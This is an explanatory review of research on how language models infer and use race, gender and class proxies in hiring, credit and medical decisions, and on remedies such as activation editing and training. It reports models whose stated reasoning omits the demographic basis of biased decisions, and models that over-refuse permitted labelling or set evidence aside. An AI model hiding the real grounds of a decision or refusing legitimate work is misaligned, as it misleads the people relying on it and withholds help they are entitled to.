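Many edits are based on the assumption that an attribute corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If h is the vector of activations at one token and layer, and u is a unit vector in that direction, the dot product h · u measures how far the activations lie along the direction. This product is called the reading here.

| Edit | New activations | Effect on the reading |
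|---|---|---|
| Add | h + αu | Rises by α |
| Delete | h − (h · u)u | Becomes 0 |
| Neutralise | h − (h · u − b)u | Becomes b, the midpoint between two groups |

An auditor of proxies wants to know whether a decision depends on what the model has already inferred from the file. Deleting or neutralising the direction that represents an attribute in the model's internal states tests this, whereas adding the direction tests whether more of the attribute would be enough to change the decision.

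Two earlier methods were designed to erase an attribute completely. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the model's activations, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats until new classifiers fail. LEACE uses a single closed-form step to make the groups' average activations identical, so that no linear classifier can separate them.

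### Gaps that returned with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited models' internal states during hiring decisions. They tested for race and gender, not class. They added names and pronouns suggesting Black or white men or women to 111 real résumés from IT workers, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which explicitly forbade favouring disadvantaged groups.

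In bare prompts, the gaps in interview rates stayed close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps then reached up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

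The gaps were hard to predict from the prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta and they answered only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also called for selective hiring. Passages praising diversity on Meta's careers page might have explained the direction of the gaps, but deleting those passages left gaps of about the same size.

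Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's identity. In one pair, Claude recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because the skills from her government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government. Some of the 63 flips were probably due to chance, but interview rates differed by 10 to 11 points in that setting, so many were not.

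Later studies mostly found gaps in the same direction. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones. In ten pairs of models, that training made both advantages about five times as large. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), ten of twelve newer models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and the other two showed no gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models reading Japanese résumés preferred women, even when told to disregard name and gender.

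### Colleges on résumés without names

Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy. They removed the names from the résumés and added one line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two with mostly white students, Georgetown and Emory. The pairs roughly match by region, with Howard and Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse and Emory in Atlanta. Karvonen and Marks also considered the colleges broadly comparable in academic standing.

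The open-weight models favoured candidates linked with the Black colleges. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and one of selective hiring at General Motors.

The college names are still an ambiguous cue. Georgetown's students tend to come from richer families than Howard's, so a model might be favouring candidates because of presumed hardship rather than race. Morehouse is a men's college, so mentioning it also reveals gender, which could have hidden part of the effect in models that favour women. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges can signal prestige and region as well as race, and use the edit to help separate these explanations.

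### The edit step by step

Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios to find directions for race and gender at each layer.

1. **Average each group.** Compute the mean activations r₊ and r₋ for the two groups, such as white and Black candidates, over all tokens.
2. **Find the direction.** Subtract one mean from the other and divide each component by its standard deviation σ, so that components that vary a lot don't dominate. Then scale the result to length 1:

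   d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001), u = d / ‖d‖.

3. **Find the midpoint.** Average the two groups' readings:

   b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).

4. **Shift the activations.** While the model reads a résumé, move every token's reading to the midpoint for both race and gender:

   v′ = v − Σ (v · u − b)u.

A real model has thousands of components per layer, but this invented example has two. The mean is (8, 5) for white candidates and (2, 1) for Black candidates, and the components' standard deviations are 2 and 1. The difference between the means is (6, 4). Dividing each component by its standard deviation gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The mean readings along u are 8.8 for white candidates and 2.0 for Black candidates, with a midpoint of 5.4.

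With a white name, a résumé has activations of (9, 5) and a reading of 9.4, which is 4.0 above the midpoint. The edit subtracts 4.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (6.6, 1.8). With a Black name, the same résumé has activations of (3, 1) and a reading of 2.6, which is 2.8 below the midpoint, so the edit adds 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (4.68, 3.24). Both versions now have a reading of 5.4.

The two versions still differ after the edit because dividing by the standard deviations turned the direction slightly away from the line between the two group means. A new probe could find the remaining difference, so the edit can remove a gap in decisions without erasing every trace of race. LEACE would have made the group means equal.

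The example also shows why the midpoint is a safer target than zero. Deleting the direction would give both versions a reading of 0, well below the group averages of 8.8 and 2.0. The later layers would then receive activations unlike those they normally process. Karvonen and Marks found that deletion worked in early trials on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but severely impaired the Gemma-3 models.

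### Smaller gaps and some side effects

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them, including the college test. To check whether the edit had damaged the models, Karvonen and Marks gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and recorded how often the models recommended an interview.

| Model | MMLU score, before → after | Interview rate in realistic prompts, before → after |
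|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

In bare prompts, where there was little bias to correct, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate. Even if its race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, bringing everyone up to the rate for Black women would have added only about 12 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient, and it lowered the model's MMLU score by 3.7 points. The results for Gemma-2 27B are easier to interpret, because its gaps shrank while its knowledge and overall interview rate barely changed.

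### What a successful edit shows about use

The college result is good evidence that the models linked the colleges with something they also link with names. The race direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so it is unlikely to reflect Georgetown's prestige or Atlanta's location. If the models had favoured Howard only for its computing courses, neutralising that direction should have made little difference.

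That shared content may include class as well as race. Crabtree and colleagues found that American names also suggest class, so a direction built from Black and white names probably contains some presumed family income. To separate the two, researchers could build a class direction from people of a single ethnic group and check whether neutralising it also narrows the gap between the colleges. The edit also neutralised race and gender together, which makes the Morehouse result harder to interpret.

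An edit can also close a gap between groups by breaking the model. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two small models on invented applicants for college places and jobs. Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with white names and about 50% of those with Black names. When they deleted 500 randomly chosen dimensions out of 2,048, the model rejected everyone, which eliminated the gap.

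They did not assume a single direction for race. They searched for a set of dimensions, called a subspace, that would behave as race should when they copied it from one applicant to another. If H(t) is the activations for one applicant and H(s) those for another, the copied version is

H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s),

where P keeps only the part inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. A good subspace makes the decision change exactly as it would if the researchers had swapped the names in the text. The best one for Gemma predicted the resulting decision 85% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, explains that copying tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while removal tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

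Replacing each applicant's component in the race subspace with an average over all races reduced Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The score measures how much decisions on the same qualifications vary with race. Editing the subspace found in admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profiles as bulleted lists, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to under 4%. The representation of race was therefore partly tied to the layout of the profiles.

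Karvonen and Marks had more success across prompts, perhaps because they used larger models and changed only two directions per layer. An auditor would still need to repeat the checks for side effects in each new setting.

### When removal fails

If a gap survives an edit, the model may still have used the attribute, because the researchers may have removed the wrong part of its internal state. The direction that best separates two groups isn't always the one that controls behaviour. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which examined conflicting instructions, adding the best-separating direction raised a measure of the model's choices from 0.13 to 0.16, while adding another direction raised it to 0.53. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that models encode in a form no single direction captures, so adding a difference of means has no effect.

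Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, got opposite results when they added and removed race in the same models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, and found a feature in Gemma-2 that responded to mentions of Black patients and also to cocaine use and incarceration. Strengthening this feature greatly increased how often the models judged that a patient might become belligerent, but the models' reasoning never mentioned race.

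Removing the feature helped in a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88% were Black before the removal and 46% after. They then gave the models realistic clinical cases that differed only in the patient's stated race. In three of five tasks, removing several race features left the racial gap unchanged. In the other two, it reduced gaps of 0.51 and 0.18 by 0.05 and 0.03 (on the model's internal scale for "yes" against "no"). Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the models may mix race with clinical concepts in complex cases, and that researchers can't remove those concepts without losing medical information.

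*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) first neutralises race or gender in a model's internal states, then adds varying amounts of it. When Llama 3.1 assessed loan applicants, changing the stated gender moved its predictions of bad credit by under 1 point, while steering its internal states produced a 5-point difference in favour of women. These results are a reason for caution about audits that steer a model towards an attribute.

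Cyberey and colleagues checked this by adding first names to the same files. When they used only the most strongly masculine and feminine names, the gap was 4.3 points, close to the internal estimate. The edit also barely changed how much the predictions depended on credit history, employment and other fields. Editing therefore revealed a sensitivity to gender in credit predictions that a weak cue had not revealed.

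Their results for race were less consistent. They asked models to judge a defendant from a sample of speech, and derived the direction for race from texts in African American and mainstream English. Pushing Saul-7B, a legal model, towards the Black end raised convictions by 20 points. A direction derived from other texts raised them by only 5, and stating that the defendant was Black lowered them by 15. Cyberey and colleagues stress that the effects of the two directions had the same sign. But stating the defendant's race had the opposite effect, which suggests that the direction captured dialect, or whatever the model associates with it, more than race.

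### Edits of socio-economic status

A few researchers have edited chatbots' internal representations of users' socio-economic status. The dashboard by Chen and colleagues let users correct the status the chatbot had inferred and see a new answer. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote conversations in which users stated their status and then mentioned foods, hobbies or character traits stereotypical of another group. They used a probe's weights to shift the model's activations back towards the stated status, which largely countered the stereotypes. These experiments show that researchers can change how a model represents a user's class, but not how that representation affects judgments about applicants.

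Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, come closer to testing judgments about individuals. They built a direction for expertise in the models' internal states by contrasting sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from novices. They then added "high income" or "low income" to professional questions put to three small models. Income changed the expertise reading, but not always as expected, and in Gemma-2-9B the reading was high for low-income users. Income also affected how complex the models' answers were, while race and gender mostly changed only the internal reading.

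In Gemma-2-2B, pushing along the same direction towards expertise raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing away from expertise lowered it to 25%. This suggests that class could affect hiring decisions through the model's estimate of competence. But Fuentes and Mueller edited expertise, not class, and did not vary income in the hiring task. The income they described was also the user's own, not their parents'. No published study appears to have edited a model's representation of caste or parents' occupation to test judgments about applicants.

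### Why family background is harder to edit

Karvonen and Marks treated race and gender as having two values each, which gives an obvious midpoint. Family background has no such midpoint, because its components, such as wealth and education, don't always match. A builder may be rich without a degree, for example. It isn't clear what value would be neutral between a surgeon's child and a farm labourer's child, or whether it should be the average for all applicants or for the country.

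Editing a single direction may also leave much of the difference between applicants in place. Suppose a model represents parents' income along one axis and parents' education along another, and a researcher builds a single direction halfway between them. Two applicants differ by 4 units in parents' income but not in parents' education, a difference of (4, 0). Neutralising the combined direction leaves a difference of (2, −2), with length 2.83, or 71% of the original. The edit has also created a difference in parents' education. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that edits work less reliably when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in inconsistent directions. Researchers could check for such inconsistency before editing by comparing directions built from parents' income, education and jobs.

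An expensive school can signal good teaching, which is legitimate information, as well as family wealth. Neutralising a direction built from school names would remove the school's effect without showing which of these the model had used. A direction built from stated parental occupations would be more informative, provided that the researcher also tested random directions and one for academic prestige. If neutralising parental background closed the gap between schools and the other edits did not, this would be good evidence that the model had used an inference about the family. If the gap remained, the model might be responding to the school itself, or the edit might have failed to remove the inference. Testing the same edit on files that state the parents' jobs would help to distinguish these explanations.

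In practice, editing and probing both require access to the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks could therefore measure gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could edit only the Gemma and Mistral models. For closed systems, the developer would have to run the test or give an auditor access to the weights.

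## Whether models can be taught not to make or use the inference

Activation editing has to run every time a model reads a file. Developers would rather train a model that doesn't need it, and employers who rent a closed model can change only the prompt. Both groups tend to describe their goal as stopping the model from inferring people's backgrounds. That can mean three different things, and a model can achieve one while failing at the others.

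| Aim | What a successful model does with the Santiago file | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Not stating the background | Declines to guess whether the applicant's family is rich | Ask it directly |
| Not inferring the background | Forms no estimate of the family's wealth as it reads | Probe its activations, using cues absent from the probe's training data |
| Not using the background | Gives the same rating with either surname, or moves it only by the reference weight | Run matched-pair tests |

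In the Chilean surname study, Claude Sonnet 5 stated a status for every elite surname but didn't use it when rating applicants, whom it rated alike. An applicant who wants a fair rating should prefer this to a model that declines to state the status but lets it affect the rating. Declining to state a background matters more for privacy, for example when a stranger asks a chatbot which caste a named person belongs to.

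### Refusing to say

A voice is a rich source of proxies, since an accent reflects where and among whom a person grew up. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, tested GPT-4o's ability to listen to recordings directly instead of reading a transcript. The model refused every time they asked directly about a speaker's ethnicity or gender.

They then had 43 synthetic voices speak the same sentence, in which a construction worker praises his or her own work, and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. With so few voices, that gap is borderline statistically significant. A similar test with a make-up salesperson also favoured men (45% against 26%), while a test of whether speakers sounded confident showed no difference. Still, the results suggest that an attribute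 can affect a model's decision even when the model refuses to name it. He and colleagues did not run the promotion test for ethnicity, so an accent might still change GPT-4o's decisions even though the model always refused to name the speaker's ethnicity.

GPT-4o also refused less often after small changes to the request, only 23% to 57% of the time, depending on the speaker's ethnic group. Its answers were right for 91% of Black speakers but for none of the Middle Eastern speakers, so it may simply have favoured some answers over others.

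OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests that involve "making inferences about a speaker that couldn't be determined solely from audio content", according to the model's system card, which He and colleagues quote. They give gender and ethnicity as examples. The training OpenAI describes concerns requests for such an inference, so a model could refuse every such request and still give a job candidate a lower score in an interview because of their accent.

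Refusals can also distort research. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked three models to label the race of 17,998 North Carolina voters from their names. The voters had reported their own race as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 50.5% of them. It refused outright for about 21% and answered "Unknown" for most of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7%.

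Haiku's labels were correct for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, and Gemini's for 78.6%. This comparison favours Haiku because it mostly skipped the hard names. An older classifier trained on voter records was correct for 90.0% of the voters that both it and Haiku labelled.

Haiku left 75% of Black voters and 68% of white voters without a label, compared with 29% of Asian voters and 18% of Hispanic voters. A missing answer was therefore about four times as likely for a Black voter as for a Hispanic one, so a refusal is itself evidence of race. Pipal and colleagues confirmed this by feeding the models' answers, including refusals, into the surname-and-address method BISG, whose accuracy rose from 74.1% to at least 77.9% with every model. Gemini's abstentions on Chilean surnames similarly revealed which ones were elite.

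The voters Haiku left unlabeled were also unrepresentative of their race, which added to the error. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55, compared with 50 for all Black voters in the sample, while those it outright refused to label tended to be younger. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. A researcher who kept only the voters Haiku labeled would have estimated the gap at more than 10 years.

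It isn't clear how far training, rather than uncertainty about a name, explains why Haiku declines to label some names. The wording of the request does affect how often it answers. In trials with 200 names, Haiku labelled 50% under the standard request, 82% when the instructions said that the labels were for research on groups, and 1% when the request used the phrase "ethnic or cultural background". The extra answers under the research framing were less reliable, and accuracy fell from 80% to 61%. Adding a voter's county, which should make the task easier, made Haiku answer less often, perhaps because the request then looked more like a question about an identifiable person.

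Models also refuse hateful requests about some groups more often than others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sent three older models 800 hateful requests, aiming each one at 41 groups in turn. The models refused more often when the target was Mexican than when it was American, Canadian or French, and more often for Jews and Muslims than for Taoists. The groups covered gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion but not class. Since training works this unevenly across groups that developers had in mind, it may not extend to class groups such as the children of cleaners.

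### Throwing out the evidence with the label

A model that notices a sensitive detail can avoid using it either by disregarding that detail and weighing everything else, or by declining to weigh any of the person's evidence. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that distinguishes these two responses.

The model has to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour, and the model states how reliable it thinks this participant is. A reliability of 1 means the report is always true, and 0.5 means it is as likely to be wrong as right, which makes it useless. The reports are true 80% of the time. Only the description of the participant changes, for example from "a white participant" to "a Black participant", so the study tests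 stated race rather than a proxy.

The models often answered exactly 0.5 and almost never gave a number just above it. Arnold and colleagues therefore treat 0.5 as a separate decision to set the report aside. If a model does this in a share π of cases and otherwise assigns an average reliability of d, the average credit it gives is

(1 − π) × d + π × 0.5.

GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, declined to assess 46% of the reports from participants described as Black and 9% of those from participants described as white. When it did assess a report, it gave Black participants slightly more credit (0.85 against 0.81). With refusals counted as 0.5, the average credit was 0.69 for Black participants (0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5) and 0.78 for white participants. An auditor who discarded the refusals, as many do, would have found a small preference for Black participants.

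This was the widest gap among ten combinations of model and reasoning effort. Opus 5 never discarded a report, GPT-5.6 Terra discarded reports somewhat more often for white participants, and Haiku 4.5 discarded about three-quarters of the reports from both groups. Irrelevant descriptions such as "left-handed" also made models discard more reports, so part of the effect is unrelated to protected groups.

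The obvious remedies made things worse by increasing the share of reports set aside. In one experiment, Arnold and colleagues told Luna, at its lower reasoning setting, to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the participant like any other. Luna then set aside 63% to 93% of the reports from each group, including participants with no description. A warning that reports are not always accurate raised the share set aside from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants.

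Feedback worked much better. Over twelve rounds, Arnold and colleagues scored the model's stated reliability and showed it whether each report had been true. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations. When they scored Luna without showing it whether the reports were true, it discarded nearly everything.

It would be risky to conclude that employers should show models the records of past applicants. In Wu and Xiao's simulated triage study, giving fields social names made models more restrained, but scored examples undid this effect. In the urn game, a model has to track one number about one person, which is far easier than working out which of twelve fields matter. An employer's records may also be biased, unlike the colour of a chip.

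A model trained to avoid considering class might ignore an applicant's school altogether, disregarding the school's physics teaching as well as its fees. Applicants whose strongest evidence appears alongside a sensitive detail, as with a scholarship for poor students, would lose the most.

### Telling the model to ignore it

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, and early results were encouraging. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 2 on a wide range of hypothetical decisions, varying age, race and gender. They found that adding sentences to the prompt, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal, greatly reduced the differences between groups.

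Nguyen and Tan tried similar instructions on the two small models whose representations of race they edited. Their bias score runs from 0, when race never changes a decision, to 50. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised its score from 13.5 to 19.6 in admissions and from 8.6 to 20.3 in hiring. Telling it that affirmative action should have no bearing on the decision brought the score to 0, because the model rejected everyone. Several instructions brought Llama 3.2 3B's admissions score to 0 by making it admit everyone, so the bias score means little without the acceptance rate.

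The closest test for class comes from medicine. *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) tested six models on two epilepsy cases, each with a rich and a poor version of the patient. Each model answered each version ten times, with and without an instruction to remove all irrelevant facts before thinking about the answer. In the diagnosis case, the models gave the correct answer for 58% of the rich versions and 13% of the poor ones without the instruction, and for 68% and 42% with it. In the treatment case, the instruction reduced the gap between rich and poor versions from 25 points to 8.

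The averages conceal large differences between models. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses for the rich and then the poor patient.

| Model | No instruction | With the instruction | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | Closed |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | Closed |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | Slightly reversed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | Widened |
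| Kimi K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | Widened |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | Opened |

The gap narrowed in three models and widened in three. Gemini and GPT-5.2 became better at diagnosing both patients, while Grok mostly became worse at diagnosing the rich patient. Kimi's gap grew, but it also became better at diagnosing both patients, so it would be odd to say the instruction failed.

The two versions also differed in much more than money. The rich patient was a male banker from Texas, while the poor one was an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes and a bad smell. Any of these details could have caused the gap. Ten repetitions of one case also provide little evidence about other cases. The study shows that an instruction can make a large difference, but not that the instruction removes a reaction to class.

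Instructions also failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring prompts and in the Japanese tests, where *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* reports the bias for both finance and health-care jobs. Employers who rely on an instruction have to test it with the same model, prompt and kind of file they will use in practice.

### What training on swapped cues involves

Training changes the model's weights, so its effect doesn't depend on an instruction in the prompt. Researchers have proposed several training methods, and an invented example shows how they differ. Two files describe the same applicant for a trainee post, with the same marks and experience, but file A names an expensive private school and file B an ordinary state school. Before training, the model scores A at 75 and B at 70.

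In **fine-tuning on swapped examples**, the developer shows the model two files that differ only in the school, gives both the same correct answer, say 72, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. Across thousands of such pairs, the school doesn't predict the answer, so using it doesn't make the model's answers more accurate.

The developer has to get the 72 from somewhere. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, show what happens when the answers come from biased past ratings. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme and converted the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a document. They left out the field for gender, but a simple model could still tell a man's application from a woman's in 99.6% of pairs. They then added an average of b points to the men's past scores, subtracted the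 same from the women's, and trained a model to predict the result. If they rewrite an application so that it seems to come from a man instead of a woman, the predicted score should change by

original gap + 2b × 0.91,

where 0.91 measures how strongly the rewriting changes the apparent gender. With b = 1, the model adds about 1.8 points in favour of men on a scale from 4 to 20. It passes on nearly all the favouritism in its training data.

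Swapping breaks this link only for the cues the developer swaps. Suppose past managers favoured applicants from rich families, and the developer swaps schools in the training set but not hobbies. Applicants from rich families still have higher ratings, and skiing still predicts wealth. The model can recover some of the old preference through skiing, and may rely on skiing more than before because the school no longer predicts wealth. A test that changes only the school would miss this.

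**Preference training** uses pairs of answers instead of one correct answer. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies a common version, Direct Preference Optimization, to gender bias. Each training item consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. For file A, the chosen answer might be a score of 72 with reasons based on the marks, and the rejected one a score of 75 that praises the applicant's connections. File B would need its own item, with 72 chosen over 70. The training minimises

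L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly the two should differ. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* uses β = 0.1. At the start, the two ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

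The subtitle of that study refers to a "bias spillover effect", in which training aimed at one attribute changes how a model treats others. This is a particular concern for class because so many cues to class are also cues to ethnicity. A developer who trains a model not to react to expensive schools should check whether its reaction to names has also changed.

A **penalty for inconsistency** works on the difference between the two files directly. The developer adds a term to the ordinary training loss:

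loss = error on the task + λ(s_A − s_B)².

With scores of 75 and 70, the squared difference is 25, and it falls to 0 when the scores match. The first term is needed because a model that gives everyone 50 is also consistent. The penalty can also allow for a justified difference. If good evidence shows that the school's teaching is worth 2 points, the developer can penalise (s_A − s_B − 2)² instead, which trains the model towards the reference weight rather than zero.

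Standard reinforcement learning doesn't compare a model's answers about one file with its answers about another. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) makes this point about ordinary reward models, which rate a model's answers during training, and about GRPO, a widely used training method. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If the model gives file A scores of 74, 75 and 76 and file B scores of 69, 70 and 71, GRPO compares the scores within each file but never between files, so the five-point gap can persist.

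The same work proposes training objectives that do enforce consistency. It requires every aspect of a model's behaviour to stay the same when only the demographic wording of the prompt changes, but says this requirement can't serve directly as a training objective for open-ended text. Judging whether two summaries of a CV treat the applicants alike is much harder than comparing two scores, because a small change of wording can alter the impression a summary gives. This kind of consistency also doesn't remove the advantage that applicants gain when private tutoring raises their exam marks.

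**Unlearning** tries to remove the association from the model. The developer collects text that expresses it, such as passages that treat an elite surname as a sign of talent, and adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting that text. The training objective usually includes another term that keeps the model's other predictions close to what they were. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes this procedure and argues that general unlearning methods can't deal with many biases at once without damaging what the model knows. The problem is worse for family background because many of the associations are true and useful. For example, a chatbot should still be able to tell a parent which schools charge high fees.

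No published study appears to have trained a language model on cues to parents' income, education or occupation and then tested its judgments on other cues. The methods above target gender, demographic wording in general, or social stereotypes. It is an open question whether any of them would carry over from schools to surnames, or from hiring to lending.

### Stereotypes that survive in indirect tests

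Developers already train models not to express prejudice, which offers some evidence about how such lessons generalise. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models text in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Models trained on human feedback were much more positive when asked openly about African Americans, but that training had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

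Dialect is a proxy for ethnic origin and to some extent for class, so this is close to the case of an applicant whose cover letter suggests a modest background. The models are now old, but the difference between the effects of stated race and dialect has appeared again since. In steering experiments by Cyberey and colleagues, telling a legal model that a defendant was Black lowered convictions, while steering its internal state towards the dialect raised them.

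Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They adapted psychological tests in which people pair words quickly, and asked eight models to pair group names with other words. Models that showed little bias on standard benchmarks still made stereotyped pairings for race, gender, religion and health, and stereotyped choices between two people. When a model must pair every word or choose between two people, its answers may reflect only a slight tendency, as the forced rankings of Sydney résumés showed, so these results are weaker evidence about how models rate single applicants.

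The effects of training also seem to depend on particular words. When Luna set aside a report from a "Black" participant in the urn game, it referred to race in 65% of its explanations. In Spanish, the OpenAI models never referred to race when the word was *negro*, the direct translation, but they did in 70% of cases when it was *afrodescendiente*. If training about race doesn't reliably generalize from one word for a group to another, training about the word "low-income" may not generalize to proxies such as a discount supermarket or a state school.

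Training models to follow instructions can enlarge the differences it should prevent, as Wang, Shen and Thaler found by comparing models before and after this training.

### Controlling what comes out or goes in

Some researchers leave the model as it is and control its output. Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025), in *AMBEDKAR*, did this for caste and religion in India. To measure how closely models linked each group with the surrounding topic, they removed the names of castes and religions from news passages and asked models to rewrite the text with the gaps filled. Restoring the right group more often indicated a closer link.

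In their method, a small model proposes several possible next words. A second model checks how likely each word is in the original passage and in an altered version, where for instance "violent" has become "peaceful". If those probabilities are p and q, with average m, the method calculates

D = ½ p log(p/m) + ½ q log(q/m)

and picks the word with the lowest D. Suppose a caste name has a probability of 0.30 in a passage about discrimination and 0.02 in the altered passage, while "teacher" has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.09. D is about 0.07 for the caste name and 0.0001 for "teacher", so the system writes "teacher".

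The method reduced correct guesses of caste by 15 to 23 percentage points, depending on the pair of models, and slowed the system by about 6%. This is the closest result to family background in this line of work, since caste is part of it. But the method changes only the system's output, and the small model that proposes the words keeps all its associations. The result therefore shows progress only toward stopping a system from stating a background. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not test ratings of applicants, and some of the small models they used the method on, such as GPT-2, are very old. They also count every correct guess as bias, although a passage may give good grounds for the guess.

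Isley and colleagues have a language model score each application on hundreds of criteria chosen by experts, such as coursework, grades and work experience, and base the final prediction only on those scores. This gives gender fewer ways to affect the decision. In their tests, this method reduced the disparities between men and women and selected better cohorts than a model that used the embeddings. They tested only gender. The language model still reads the whole application when it assigns the scores, so an employer would need to run matched-pair tests on that step too.

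They also found that, even with no favouritism added to the past scores, the model based on embeddings rated an application about 0.6 points higher when it seemed to come from a woman. The gap almost disappeared when they gave the model more information about past performance, and they suggest that the model had been using gender as a substitute for relevant facts missing from the embeddings. In school counselling, concrete marks and attendance figures similarly greatly reduced the effect of a class label. Giving a model better evidence may do more to stop it using a proxy than training it to ignore the proxy.

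### Inferences worth keeping

A model that never inferred family background would be worse at some legitimate tasks. Many British universities ask for slightly lower grades from applicants who attended struggling schools or grew up in poor areas. The English research found that state-school students outperformed private-school students with the same entry grades, which supports the practice as a way of predicting performance. Some universities would also defend it on other grounds. A model trained to give identical ratings regardless of school could not help carry out this policy.

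Doctors also have reason to consider a patient's circumstances. Damp housing can worsen a child's asthma, and a patient who can't afford a drug may take less of it than prescribed. In the epilepsy cases, poverty did not justify missing the diagnosis, but it might well be a reason to ask the patient about the cost of her medication. The instruction "Ignore irrelevant details" leaves the model to judge which details are irrelevant.

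People who check for discrimination also need these inferences. An employer who has never recorded applicants' race can't compare outcomes by race without estimating it. Pipal and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing the shares of white and Black voters registered as Democrats. The true gap was 52.9 percentage points. When they gave each voter a single racial label, every tool understated the gap, by 36% to 65%. BIRDiE, a statistical method that combines each person's racial probabilities with the outcome, estimated it at 54.1 points.

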